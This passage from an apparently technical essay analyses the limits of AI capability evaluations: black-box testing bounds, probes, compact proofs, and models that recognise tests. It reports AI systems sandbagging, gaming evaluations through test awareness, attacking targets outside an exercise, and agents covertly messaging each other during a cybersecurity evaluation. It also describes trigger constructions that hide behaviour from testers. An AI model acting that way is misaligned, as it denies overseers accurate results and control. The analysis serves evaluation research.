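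Choosing the prompts more cleverly does not solve the problem in general. Wu and colleagues study functions from n bits to 0 or 1 that a circuit of limited size can compute. An evaluator chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs, then estimates how many of all possible inputs give 1. In their paper, a 1 marks a wrong answer, so the count measures how far a model is from perfect at a rule-like task such as arithmetic. The same mathematics applies if a 1 marks a prompt that gets a dangerous result.

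Let M be the error that the evaluator is allowed in the estimate. The proof is a short game:

1. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, the function is 0 everywhere. If it lands tails, the function is 1 on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position, and 0 elsewhere.
2. The evaluator makes T queries. The chance that any of them lands in the block is at most T(2M + 1)/2^n. Suppose T is small enough to make this at most 1/4.
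3. If every output is 0, the evaluator cannot tell which function it has. The true counts are 0 and 2M + 1, and no single estimate is within M of both.
4. The evaluator is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs of 40 bits, the length of five typed characters. By this argument, 275 million queries are not enough to establish whether none of these inputs works or 1,001 of them do. A simple program can produce the hidden block with two comparisons, so the number of queries needed can far exceed the length of the program under test.

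The theorem covers the worst function in a large class, and it fails for some smaller classes. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output 1 when the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd. Every parity function except the one that is always 0 outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs, so twenty random queries would all return 0 only about once in a million times. If someone could show that a language model's successes are spread out in a similar way, a run of queries with no successes would give a real upper bound. Wu and colleagues expect the impossibility result to extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models, but do not prove it.

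An attacker who doesn't know where the block is has the same odds of finding it as the evaluator. If the elicitation budget includes the effort of finding a strategy, a block that nobody can find within the budget poses no danger at that budget. A test that finds nothing is much less reassuring when an attacker already knows the location, or when many users together send far more prompts than the evaluator did and share what works.

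Cryptography can give evaluators with inside knowledge an overwhelming advantage. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert without a secret. It proves that evaluators with limited computing power cannot distinguish certain unsafe models from safe ones without the secret.

### Models that could imitate weaker ones

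Mahran argues that behavioural tests would give only a lower bound even if the evaluator could try every input. His theory starts from the distinctions an agent can draw. Inputs that look the same to the agent form a group, and the groups form a *partition* of the inputs. The main assumption is that the agent's reply depends only on the input's group.

In one of his examples, an input is the solution to a problem. Its reasoning is valid or flawed, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. The judge reads only the final answer. Each model must return a solution that the judge cannot distinguish from the one the model received.

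- One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, but always returns a valid solution with the same answer.
- Another model reads only the final answer and returns exactly the same replies. The judge has no way to tell these two models apart.
- A third model mistakes every 8 for a 3. It has to give the same reply to a solution that ends in 3 and one that ends in 8, so it fails at least one of them.

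A model that passes every item can draw at least the judge's distinctions, because it can't act on a distinction it can't draw. Passing doesn't show how many more it can draw. A model that fails may be ignoring a distinction it can draw, so failing shows that it can't draw the distinction only if the model is *cooperative*, meaning that it passes whenever it can.

A sharper judge helps detect a clumsy imitation of a weaker model, but not an exact one. A model that draws all the distinctions a weaker model draws could in principle give exactly the same replies, and no judge who sees only behaviour could then tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that a safety argument that uses only behavioural tests to show that a model lacks a capability must assume that the model cooperates.

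The theorem proves only that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists. The model might be unable to compute it, might not know how the weaker model behaves, or might have no tendency to hide anything. Failed tests cannot show that the model is trying, but they can still be good evidence that it lacks the capability if the evaluator has separate reasons to think it is trying.

The theory also concerns which inputs a system can distinguish, not what skills it has. A program that only copies its input distinguishes every input from every other. Mahran accepts that a system able to copy its prompt already has the finest possible partition of inputs. His theory therefore cannot attribute such a system's failures to a missing distinction. They must come from a lack of skill or from concealment, and the theory does not bound skill.

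Finally, the theorem covers only a fixed model that keeps no memory between queries, so it does not apply when the elicitation budget includes training. Training might stop the imitation, but the theory does not guarantee that it would.

### A red team in place of the attacker

Clymer's post for Redwood Research describes *human-bounding elicitation*, in which a red team stands in for the expected attackers and has to bound only what those people will achieve. The main evidence for such a bound is a comparison of the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. The red team can use any newly published techniques that the attackers can use.

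The red team has to be much stronger than the attackers, because luck affects any search. Suppose that each person-week of searching produces one strategy, drawn independently from the same pool of ideas whoever does the work. The best strategy overall is then equally likely to come from any of the weeks. If the red team works for r weeks and all the attackers together work for a weeks, the red team finds the best strategy with probability

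r / (r + a).

With equal effort, this probability is only one half. To reach 95%, the red team needs 19 times the attackers' total effort. By this calculation, the 100 full-time contractors in Clymer's example would be enough against about five equally skilled attackers working for the same length of time. They could be enough against more attackers if they were more skilled than the attackers, or if the developer left a safety margin so that only a much better strategy would matter.

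The comparison also goes out of date. Clymer restricts it to *stationary* deployments, in which the model and its surroundings don't change. As scaffolds and training methods improve, the developer has to repeat the test and respond if the result gets worse. The developer can do this only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can gain an advantage from access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. A bound that relies on this advantage fails if someone steals the weights. Comparing evaluators with the most capable attackers, such as governments, is difficult because information about those attackers' abilities is secret. A red team may also overlook an entire kind of attack, in which case its failures provide no bound on what an attacker could do using that kind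 of attack.

The other substitution guards against a model that does worse in the test than in deployment. Clymer calls it *generalization-bounding elicitation*. The developer usually makes the substitute by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task or a similar one.

This gives an upper bound only if the training rewards the best performance the model is capable of, and training on human examples may not do that. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to imitate the experts might give up a method that suits it better. Training by trial and error avoids this problem, but it needs a judge who can recognise good work, including work that no human could have produced.

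### Limits from a model's internals and design

An evaluator who has the weights can also examine what the model computes before it replies. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used probes to check whether 11 models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. The probes generally distinguished the two better than the models' own answers did. In a model with one billion parameters, the probe scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's answers were correct 50.8% of the time.

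Results like this can raise a lower bound, because they reveal a distinction that behaviour does not. They do not provide an upper bound, because the model may represent two inputs differently even when a probe gives the same reading for both. Mahran shows that a probe can prove a distinction is absent only where it loses none of the information in the values it reads. Detecting a distinction also doesn't establish that the model can use it to complete a task.

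*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves, under its assumptions, that probing can overcome the barriers to black-box testing, and gives a formula for the number of samples required. Such a guarantee helps only if someone has first found a probe whose readings differ between the safe and the unsafe model.

A model's design sometimes rules out an ability directly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a deliberately trivial example: GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cannot process audio, which is clear from its architecture and training data. Even this limit depends on the elicitation budget. If the budget includes a speech-to-text program, a strategy can give GPT-2 a transcript of a recording.

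*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses a model's design to set an upper limit on something more relevant to current models: how long a chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a form that people can read. It defines this limit by the depth of the circuit that carries out the computation rather than by testing, partly because there is no standard way to elicit the corresponding abilities. With too little elicitation, a model might be sandbagging, and heavy fine-tuning might teach it new abilities.

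Circuit depth sets an upper bound on the number of sequential steps a model can compute. It would bound a dangerous capability only if someone also proved that the task needs more sequential steps than the circuit allows. Even then, a model that can write out its reasoning can exceed the limit, because the limit covers only the computation between readable outputs.

Developers without such a proof usually rely on a wide safety margin instead. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that they need one because someone may improve the scaffolding after release. GPT-2 is so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even in that case the paper considers it difficult to rule out that later modifications would make an AI system dangerous. It also judges that inability arguments scale poorly, because an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous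 capabilities too.

### Proofs computed from the weights

The closest counterpart to a cryptographic upper bound is a mathematical proof about a particular trained network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 very small transformers. Each has a single layer and must output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks are correct on 99.92% of inputs.

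There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can run them all and find the exact accuracy. The aim was to find shorter proofs by working out how the networks operate. The attention mechanism, which decides how much weight each input number gets, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight, and the network copies it to the output.

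A proof that uses this explanation still has to deal with everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm the accuracy most. If the network would still be correct, the proof counts the input as a success. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
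|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and extend the result to the rest | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to avoid most of those checks as well | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement in how error terms are added | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second method takes about four million times less computing than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees because small unexplained errors compound. When a proof multiplies several slightly inexact matrices and nobody knows how their errors interact, it has to allow for the worst possible combination. In one case, this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

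These proofs give lower bounds on accuracy, but the method works with any exactly defined score. If each input scores 1 when the network fails and 0 when it succeeds, a proof that the average score is at least b also proves that the success rate is at most 1 − b. Proving this upper bound requires assuming that the unexplained parts help the network succeed, whereas the lower bound on accuracy required assuming that they do harm. A poor explanation would therefore give an upper bound close to 100%.

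This would still bound only one way of using the network. Suppose these networks could also take a prompt of ten numbers before the four that matter. There are 64^10, or 2^60, such prompts, so covering them all by running every input would take at least 2^107 operations. A language model has a far larger vocabulary and accepts far longer prompts. A shorter proof would need an explanation of how the model responds to prompts in general. If the budget included fine-tuning, the proof would have to cover every network the training could produce.

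The proof also needs an exact formula for success. Such a formula exists for "outputs the largest of four numbers", but nobody can write one for "helps an amateur produce a pathogen". If the proof covered a proxy task instead, the evaluator would have to argue separately that the proxy is close enough to the real task.

Later work has extended the approach without removing these obstacles. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification programs to find parts of vision networks that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee covers far more than a finite list of test cases, but still only a small part of all possible inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers in the same line as Gross and colleagues, and presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation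 gives a tighter bound.

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way forward may be to replace worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts with assumptions about how they typically behave. This might keep the bounds useful in larger networks, but the proof would then depend on a conjecture that the unexplained errors do not happen to reinforce one another, much as the bound for CBC-MAC depends on a conjecture about AES. But a conjecture about a newly trained model would have no long record of failed attempts to refute it, and each new model would need its own conjecture.

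## What fails when the model's behaviour is not a fixed function

The small transformers that Gross and colleagues analysed are fixed functions: the same four numbers always give the same output. The oracles in the cryptographic examples are fixed too, once someone has chosen the key. A commercial AI service can respond differently to the same prompt, for five reasons:

- The software chooses words partly at random.
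- The reply depends on the rest of the context, including any signs of a test.
- The model or its surroundings carry memory from one attempt to the next.
- The company updates the model, routes some prompts to another model, or changes its safeguards.
- The evaluator trains the model in order to get more out of it.

These departures have different effects on the certified lower bound, on any upper bound, and on a forecast of how often the model will succeed in deployment.

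| Departure | Lower bound | Upper bound | Forecast for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Holds | No harm | Holds if users get the same settings |
| Dependence on context | Holds for anyone who can supply the context | Failures say nothing about untested contexts | May be too high or too low |
| Memory or shared state | A success stands, but the certified rate may be wrong | Many linked failures may count as one | Multiplying the rates of separate steps or attempts can be far off |
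| Updates, routing and changed safeguards | Holds for the version tested, expires for the service | Expires | Expires |
| Elicitation by training | Holds only if the budget includes the training | Must cover every model the training could produce | Applies only to people who can train the model |

### Random sampling

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. The exact binomial limit allows for this, because the success rate p can reflect chance in the choice of task, in the model's sampling, or in both. Mahran counts the random seed, the number that determines the draws, as part of the input, which makes the model a fixed function again.

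Random replies would make the birthday attack on CBC-MAC fail, but they don't invalidate a certified lower bound, because the evaluator only counts successes.

Randomness can even help the evaluator find a capability. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of samples but fails when the software always picks the most probable token. Twenty independent samples have an 88% chance of including at least one success, while twenty attempts using the most probable token all give the same wrong answer. The sampling settings are therefore part of the elicitation strategy, and the evaluator should report them.

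### Contexts that the test never reached

The context is everything the model receives, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the output of any tools, and details that suggest the task is artificial. A model that reacts to all of this is still a fixed function, but its input is the whole context rather than the task alone.

A success in one context still establishes a lower bound on the model's capability, even if the model fails in other contexts. If a model exploits a flaw only when the prompt describes the task as a competition, an attacker can describe it that way too. The bound holds for every budget that lets the attacker supply the same context. It may not hold for chatbot users if the evaluator used a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that only the developer can write.

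Failures are less informative, because a small change of context can have a large effect. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. An evaluator who had tested only the more explicit instructions would have underestimated the rate under the other instructions by a factor of about thirty.

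*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* calculates how easily a test can miss the context that matters. Suppose a model behaves differently only when its input contains some trigger, and a random test input contains the trigger with probability ε. The probability that m independent test inputs all miss it is

(1 − ε)^m.

On average, the evaluator needs 1/ε inputs to hit the trigger. Trying ln(1/η)/ε inputs is enough to hit it with probability at least 1 − η.

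With ε = 0.001, an evaluator needs 1,000 inputs on average to meet the trigger, but one who stops after 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. The formula gives 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of meeting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The exact number for 95% is 2,995, the same as for excluding a success rate of 0.1%. These figures assume that the model always reveals the different behaviour when the trigger is present. If it did so only a tenth of the time, a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour would take about 30,000 inputs.

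The test is most misleading when the trigger is rare in testing and common in deployment. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its makers tested with very little snow, and whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. Let δ be the probability that an input in deployment contains the trigger, and compare two models. One never succeeds at the dangerous task, and the other succeeds exactly when the trigger is present. Their success rates in deployment are 0 and δ. However the evaluator estimates this rate from m random test inputs, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least

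(δ/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and m = 100, that is about 11 percentage points.

The paper shows that choosing inputs cleverly instead of at random doesn't help the evaluator in the worst case. A model could mark each possible input as a trigger with probability ε, using a formula with secret random coefficients. Until the evaluator hits a trigger, the model replies exactly as it would if it had none, so the replies give no clue about where the triggers are. Each new query therefore has the same probability ε of hitting one, and the chance that m queries hit any is at most mε. With ε = 0.001, a hundred queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting a trigger, even if the evaluator chooses each one after studying all the earlier replies.

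In this construction, the marked inputs are on average as rare in deployment as in the test. They can be much more common in deployment and still evade a clever search only if someone on the deployment side knows something the evaluator doesn't, as in the paper's result on trapdoor functions.

These are worst cases over models constructed for the proof. According to the paper, they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. A trigger in a real model might be a recognisable feature, such as snow or a language, which an evaluator could guess. Existing methods for finding planted triggers also rely on regularities that the constructed models lack. The result still rules out any guarantee that relies on queries alone and covers every possible model.

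### How often models recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could perform differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. After reading a transcript, each model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

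Given one random transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test transcript higher between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model did best, with scores rising from 76% to 89% for Anthropic's models, from 76% to 87% for Google's, and from 78% to 83% for OpenAI's.

The method of measurement affects these figures. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers. A fixed set of questions also lowered some models' scores by up to 8 percentage points, so the researchers chose questions separately for each model. Whether a model seems to recognise a test can also depend on the question. When asked about the purpose of transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure its performance, but when asked about their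 origin, it usually answered that they came from a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. Without that assumption, their figures are only lower bounds on the ability to recognise tests, as with any successful elicitation.

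Another method is to search the reasoning a model writes before it answers for remarks about a possible test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting, according to OpenAI's system card. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only a few days for testing.

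Remarks about being tested are less common when the tasks are more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%. The original runs were real work, so a model's reasoning sometimes mentions a test when there is none.

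Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 showed significantly more awareness of being tested in its written output than earlier models did, and that its internal activations largely separated tests from real use.

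### Whether recognition changes the results

Most of the published evidence is about what models choose to do, such as following rules or deceiving users, rather than the skills that capability tests measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, the results are evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour.

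In other cases, the effect seems small. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model showed written awareness of being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer. Anthropic reported only modest behavioural effects for Sonnet 5, but it had less confidence in one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025. In that model's system card, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results because the model showed clear awareness in all three scenarios, and the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

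Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists cases in which GPT-5 sandbagged, deliberately doing worse on an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo designed these scenarios to bring out deception, so they show that the model can sandbag but not how often it does so in ordinary capability tests. OpenAI also found that monitors built to detect sandbagging could miss it when Astra was instructed to underperform. So when a model fails a test and such a monitor gives no warning, an evaluator still can't be sure that the model was trying.

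*The Evaluation Differential* points out that a model can also raise its score by recognising which benchmark it is being tested on and looking up the answers. The evaluator should count such runs as failures, like any other run that uses leaked answers.

If evaluators knew how often a model recognised a test, they could bound how far the test understated its success rate. Let p be the measured success rate and w the share of runs in which the model recognised the test. If the model had never recognised the test, the other runs would have gone the same way and at most all of the recognised runs would have succeeded, so the success rate of the same strategy on the same tasks would be at most p + w. With a measured rate of 10%, the true rate could be as high as 19.6% if the model recognised the test in 9.6% of runs, and as high as 60% if it did so in half of them. Evaluators can't establish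 w from the model's written remarks, because in some runs it recognises the test without saying so. The bound also covers only the strategy tested, and Mahran's argument that a perfect imitation of a weaker model leaves no trace in the model's behaviour still applies.

Sandbagging does not invalidate a certified lower bound as long as the successes are real. If the model held back in some runs, the evaluator certifies a lower rate than the model could have achieved, but that rate is still a valid lower bound.

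### Memory and shared state

Memory is a greater threat to the lower bound, because the exact binomial limit assumes independent trials. Suppose that all 20 trials in a test session use the same shared folder, which has a 30% chance of containing a useful file. With the file, the model succeeds in every trial, and without it, the model fails in every trial. In 30% of sessions, the evaluator would see 20 successes and certify a success rate of at least 86%, although the average rate is 30%. The certified bound would therefore be wrong in 30% of sessions, when the method is supposed to limit such errors to 5%.

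Linked failures are just as misleading. When trials are independent, 299 failures in a row rule out success rates above 1% with 95% confidence. But if one random outcome decides all 299 trials, they count as a single failure, which rules out only rates above 95% at the same confidence level.

When trials within a session are linked, the evaluator can still use them by restarting everything between sessions and counting only one task from each, chosen in advance. The results on those tasks are independent, but ten sessions of 20 tasks then give only ten trials for the exact limit, however well the model does on the other 190.

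Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a hidden coin to show how dependence can invalidate a certificate for a task with several steps. Their agent has two attempts to complete a two-step task, and it keeps its progress between them. The coin is flipped once for the whole campaign, with probability r of heads, and every attempt succeeds on heads and fails on tails. An evaluator who tests either step from a fresh start finds a success rate of r. If the steps were independent, the agent would finish with probability r², but it finishes with probability r because success at the first step guarantees success at the second.

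With r = 10%, the true probability is 10%, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 1%. The error grows with the number of steps. If a single random draw decided every step of a campaign, the record of 40 failures on a four-step task would be consistent with an 8.8% chance of completing it, whereas multiplying the four rates gave about 6 in 100,000.

Their certificate rules out this case only by assuming, without testing, that the agent never does better in deployment than in the test. This assumption must hold after every possible history, including everything in the agent's memory, not just on average.

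Dependence between steps can also make the product of their success rates too high. Suppose a coin flipped at the start of each run determines which step the agent can pass: only the first on heads, only the second on tails. Each step succeeds 50% of the time when tested separately, so multiplying the rates predicts 25% success on the whole task, but the agent never completes it. Measuring success over complete runs, each with a fresh start, avoids both overestimating and underestimating the rate, because the coin is flipped again for each run.

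Agents that communicate can also link trials that the evaluator meant to keep separate. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. When OpenAI later examined its models' reasoning on very similar problems, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and in 0.2% of cases it arguably tried to make contact. A few such runs could spread a solution to many others, so evaluators need to check that runs were isolated before treating them as independent.

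### Restarting the model

Cryptographers often reason about an adversary by running it inside another program. In Rogaway's reductions, that program may reset the adversary and run it again, provided that the adversary receives fresh random numbers each time, which the program may not see or control. Independent trials likewise need an identical starting state and new randomness for each run.

An evaluator with frozen weights can keep earlier runs from affecting later ones. Before each run, they load the same weights, clear the conversation, restore the computers and files from a clean copy, and choose a new random seed. They also have to remove anything an earlier run may have left elsewhere, such as a stored reply or a change to a shared account.

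Opening a new conversation on a live service may not fully reset it, because the user can't erase what the company has recorded about earlier ones. OpenAI describes a safeguard called *safety context* that combines signals from several conversations, and it has trained Astra to refuse users flagged as high-risk more often. The system may therefore be more likely to refuse an attacker's tenth attempt than the first. The formula for repeated independent attempts could then greatly overstate the attacker's chance of success.

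The budget should therefore specify how often a strategy can reset the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can reset it as often as they like, and can also save its state halfway through a task and return to that state after a failure. A lower bound obtained with unlimited resets and saved states applies to that person, but not necessarily to a customer who can only use the model through a hosted service.

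Rogaway's idea of a black box is broad enough to include a person's brain, but participants in uplift trials cannot be reset, because they remember the tasks they have attempted. Ten attempts by one person are therefore not ten independent trials of what an amateur can do with the model.

### Certificates that expire

A lower bound on cap(M, B) stays true of the particular weights tested for as long as anyone has them, but a claim about a commercial service can become false when the company changes what it serves under the same name. The version tested before release may also differ slightly from the final one. Apollo's results for Astra come from a version that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

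Safeguards can change within days. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and noted on June 11 that it had revised the safeguards on frontier AI development described in the card. A success rate measured under the first version of a safeguard may not hold under the second.

Routing makes it harder to know which model a test has measured. Fable 5 passed some prompts to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and the company included the older model's answers in the score. Another company, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

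If the service sends a share g of runs to a second model, the measured success rate is

(1 − g) × p₁ + g × p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two models on the runs that each one handles. Suppose these are 80% and 20%. With g = 8%, the result is about 75%, which is close to the stronger model's rate. With g = 100%, it is 20% and contains no information about the stronger model. A null result on biology questions through such a service says little about the weights, which someone might steal or use without the safeguards.

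A certificate can survive a small change to the model with a lower bound. If an update affects at most a share g of runs on the same tasks, and the other runs go as before, the success rate can fall by at most g. A certified lower bound of 21% therefore drops to 13% after a change that affects 8% of runs. The share has to be measured on the tasks the certificate covers, since we can't infer how many hacking runs changed from the share on general questions. It also has to count whole runs rather than replies. If the service reroutes 1% of replies independently, about 63% of runs with 100 replies will contain at least one rerouted reply.

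The same weights can also appear in several products. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the models' system card, describes them as the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top. If an evaluator gets a result through Fable's classifiers and counts every blocked or rerouted run as a failure, the lower bound also holds for Mythos, because the strategy would have worked without the classifiers. A lower bound measured on Mythos doesn't necessarily hold for Fable, because the classifiers might block the strategy.

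Upper bounds expire for the opposite reason. An update might make the model more capable or weaken a safeguard that had stopped it. New evidence about the tests can also undermine a forecast, even if the model hasn't changed. In the system card for the two 5.1 models, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

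### Training the model to elicit more

Fine-tuning also changes the model, but the evaluator controls it, unlike updates. As with the clue pages, the resulting lower bound holds only for budgets that include the training. The evaluator can keep a copy of the original weights and test it separately.

A failed attempt to elicit a capability by training rules out even less than a failed prompt does. The evaluator has tested only one training set, one method and one set of random choices. Each alternative would have produced a different model, and an upper bound has to cover all of those models.

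Training can also change how a model reacts to tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written awareness of evaluations rose from 20% to 80% during training. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on tasks that look like tests may therefore change both its skill and its ability to recognise the next test. The evaluator cannot tell from a better score which change caused it, but the success still counts toward the lower bound.

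The same reasoning applies when evaluators alter a model's internal activations while it runs. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing activation patterns linked to test recognition changed the models' safety-related behaviour. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task only with such a pattern removed, the lower bound holds for people who can make the same change, which normally means people with the weights. The result doesn't establish how often ordinary users would succeed, because the model they use still has the pattern. Nor does it establish that the unmodified model was sandbagging, since the alteration may have affected something else the task depends on.

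## How close elicitation comes to a model's true capability

A certified lower bound can be correct and still lie far below the capability function, the highest success rate that any strategy within the budget could reach. Nobody knows this rate for an ordinary model, so evaluators can only observe how far the measured score rises as they put more effort into elicitation. A *locked model* is a research model trained to hide an ability it is known to have, which lets researchers measure how much of that ability elicitation misses.

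### From 0.05 to 1.00 on the same tasks

Barnett and Thiergart give 5% as GPT-4 Turbo's first result on buffer overflows. That figure is an average score of 0.05, including partial credit, on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta released in 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the original prompt and got only partial solutions. The model earned half a point on a task when the length of its input happened to fall within a particular four-byte range.

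The original prompt contained a program's entire source code and demanded an answer in a fixed format, with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand instead let the model work for up to 16 steps with a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and a program checked its answers automatically. These are GPT-4 Turbo's average scores in their tests:

| Attempts per task | Original prompt | Steps and tools |
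|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the score tenfold, but only to a fifth of what the model could achieve. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off near 0.50 with further attempts, because the prompt was producing only half-point solutions. An evaluator who kept adding attempts until the score stopped rising could have mistaken 0.50 for the model's limit.

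Small changes to the instructions also affected scores. Neither version told the model that it had to exploit a memory flaw. With tools and 20 attempts, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.26 without that information and 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence stating it.

The tools did not always help. On a harder set of tasks, in which the model had to crash a program, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 on a single attempt with the plain prompt and 0.22 with the tools. Some of those tasks originally contained an easy solution that their designers hadn't intended. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55, so part of the apparent gain from elicitation came from a flaw in the test.

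### Scores against token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change as the token budget grows. They worked mainly at AISI and tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though they did not run every model on every test. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when a conversation grew too long, a summary replaced its earlier parts. The table gives the average gain from extending the budget beyond what published evaluations typically allow.

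| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
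| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because their typical token budgets are already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

McFadyen and colleagues count a model's score as having nearly levelled off if, at the end of the token budget, it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. All six models on HealthBench had nearly levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

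AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated corporate network, for seven models released up to February 2026, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. According to AISI, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts was also still improving at 100 million. In McFadyen and colleagues' later data, two of five models levelled off before that limit: Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score, and a newer version of Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, including the industrial one on which the earlier version had failed. Because the two versions have different weights, this success doesn't establish that the earlier one could have done the same with better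 elicitation.

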